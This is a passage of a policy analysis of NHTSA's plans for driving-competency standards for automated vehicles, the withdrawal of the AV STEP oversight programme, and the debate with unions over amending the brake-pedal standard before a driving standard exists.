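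Much of the technical work will go through ASCEND (Advancing America's Safety and Competitiveness for the Evolution of National Deployments), a consortium NHTSA is setting up with SAE International. Morrison said in *SAE ATS Keynote*, a speech on 30 July, that driving competency was its top priority. He wants competency standards within the first year and the programme finished within three. NHTSA has also invited companies to help develop tests at its research centre in Ohio.

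NHTSA needs the companies' help because they know best where their software fails. But the companies also benefit from tests their cars already pass. The agency would still have to propose any resulting standard publicly and answer the comments, so outsiders could object, but by then the consortium will have chosen most of the test scenarios.

The legal requirement that a test be objective causes the hardest problem. A manufacturer must be able to know "with certainty" whether its vehicle complies, as Morrison put it in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). NHTSA therefore has to publish the test in advance, and a developer can then train its software on it. For example, a test might have a car approach a closed lane on a track at 100 km/h, with cones ten metres apart. Software could learn to handle this layout perfectly and still drive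 between cones set further apart.

NHTSA could reduce the problem by publishing a range of conditions and picking the test conditions from it on the day of the test. The rule might cover any approach speed from 50 to 110 km/h and cone spacing from 5 to 20 metres, in both daylight and darkness. The test would remain objective because each combination would have a definite pass or fail. The manufacturer would have to certify that the car could pass all of them. A developer could still neglect conditions outside the range. In Phoenix, Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs, and a test based on cones would not have revealed that.

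Repeating a test also proves less than one might expect. If a car makes no mistake in n independent runs, the highest failure rate still consistent with that result, at 95 percent confidence, is roughly:

3 / n

Even if a car passes 100 test runs without a failure, its true failure rate could be as high as 3 percent. At that rate, a fleet that met 1,000 closed lanes a month would drive into about 30 of them. Simulation allows far more runs, but NHTSA would have to show that the simulated cones, signs and sensors behave like real ones.

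A manufacturer certifies a car as built. The brakes change little after that except through wear, but the driving software can change quickly. Waymo replaced the software in its freeway fleet in less than two weeks. A driving standard would need to specify what happens when a car's software changes after the car has passed.

Other countries have accepted less objective methods. On 24 June 2026, two days before the brake proposal appeared, a United Nations forum adopted global rules on automated driving, with the United States voting in favour. Under the draft that NHTSA opened for comment, each manufacturer would need a safety management system, monitoring after launch and a "safety case", a documented argument that the vehicle is safe enough. An assessor who reads a safety case can ask about floods and hand signals as well as cones, so it is harder to train a vehicle just to pass. But two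 assessors may reach different conclusions about the same safety case. Morrison called the rules a starting point and said they were not specific enough to work as an American standard.

Meanwhile, NHTSA will release drafts of its updated voluntary guidance chapter by chapter and accept comments for a year. Morrison's reason for the guidance is that "it's not fair or good public policy to play whack-a-mole", taking enforcement action against companies without telling them what the agency expects.

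### The oversight programme that NHTSA withdrew

NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program*, known as AV STEP, set out a more structured plan for the interim. NHTSA published it on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. It would have set up a voluntary national programme for manufacturers, software developers and fleet operators. Participants would have accepted reporting and public disclosure requirements, and independent assessors would have helped judge safety. In return, participants could have received exemptions from the standards.

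NHTSA withdrew the plan on 26 June 2026, the day it published the brake proposal. The programme was meant to bring a large volume of driverless operations under the agency's oversight, and NHTSA dropped it mainly because comments suggested that participation would be "minimal". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation warned that for most applicants the reporting burden would probably outweigh the benefit. The ACES Mobility Coalition, another industry group, said the programme would add restrictions without meaningfully improving safety. Commenters also disagreed about the role of the states and about the independent assessors. NHTSA added that it was meeting some of the same goals through faster exemptions and a simpler crash-reporting order.

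The National Safety Council, a nonprofit, instead wanted NHTSA to make the voluntary programme mandatory. It argued that unproven technology should not operate on public roads where conditions are unpredictable.

Low participation is a sound reason to drop a voluntary programme, but it does not mean the oversight was unnecessary. The companies with the weakest safety evidence would have had the least reason to volunteer. A mandatory programme would have been harder to adopt because American law relies on manufacturers to certify their own vehicles. Congress would probably have to act before NHTSA could require outside approval of every driverless car. The agency could still have required more information from companies, as it does with crash reports.

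The carmakers did not oppose federal rules in general. In its comment on AV STEP, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025) said that any data from the programme should help NHTSA write objective, practicable standards for automated driving. With AV STEP gone, the agency will have to get that data from ASCEND, crash reports and the conditions on exemptions.

### Should the driving standard come first?

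The Transportation Trades Department, a union federation, says in its comment on the brake proposal that NHTSA should not amend existing standards to make room for "untested autonomous technologies". It also endorses a separate comment by the Transport Workers Union.

The federation also has jobs to protect. It worries that the amendment could make it easier to introduce driverless commercial vehicles, and it insists that public transport will always need human operators. Concern about jobs explains some of its opposition, but its safety argument does not depend on that concern.

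That argument is strongest on scale, because a software fault in a larger fleet exposes more people before anyone corrects it. Once NHTSA has amended the brake standard and the others in the way, a company could make purpose-built robotaxis without the cap and conditions of an exemption, and without showing anyone how they drive. A recall comes only after the software has made mistakes on public roads, and in Waymo's case the mistakes continued after the remedy.

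NHTSA and the industry can answer that requiring a brake pedal does not ensure that a driverless car brakes when it should, because a pedal does not help software recognise a closed lane. If the agency withdrew the proposal, Waymo could still add converted cars that have pedals and run the same software, and nobody would test their driving either. Morrison argues that what matters is whether the vehicle can stop within a reasonable distance. NHTSA can also use its defect authority against unsafe driving by any car, with or without a pedal.

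The unions are right that federal oversight of driving is thin, and Morrison partly conceded this in the remark about whack-a-mole. NHTSA is also right that a pedal rule is a poor substitute for a driving rule, because it restrains companies based on their cabin design rather than the quality of their software. A company with excellent software and no pedals faces a cap, while one with worse software and full controls does not.

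How much the order matters depends on how long the driving standard takes. If ASCEND delivers its first competency standards in July 2027 and NHTSA turns them into a proposal by the end of that year, a final rule could follow at the end of 2028 if the agency needs 12 months, or at the end of 2029 if it needs 24, as it did for the crash-protection rule. The usual delay before a standard takes effect would add about six months. Morrison hopes NHTSA will finish by January 2029, but Sidley doubts it will. The Transportation Department's national strategy, published in September, changes no rules itself. *What DOT's AV Strategy Means for Trucking* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that the strategy lists driving standards among its priorities up to 2030.

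Following the order the unions want would therefore probably keep the pedal requirement until 2029 or 2030. In the meantime, companies could still apply for exemptions for purpose-built robotaxis. Zoox is still far below its cap and would lose little by waiting. Tesla would lose much more because it wants to build Cybercabs in large numbers. It has also published far less evidence than Waymo about how safely its cars drive without anyone at the wheel.
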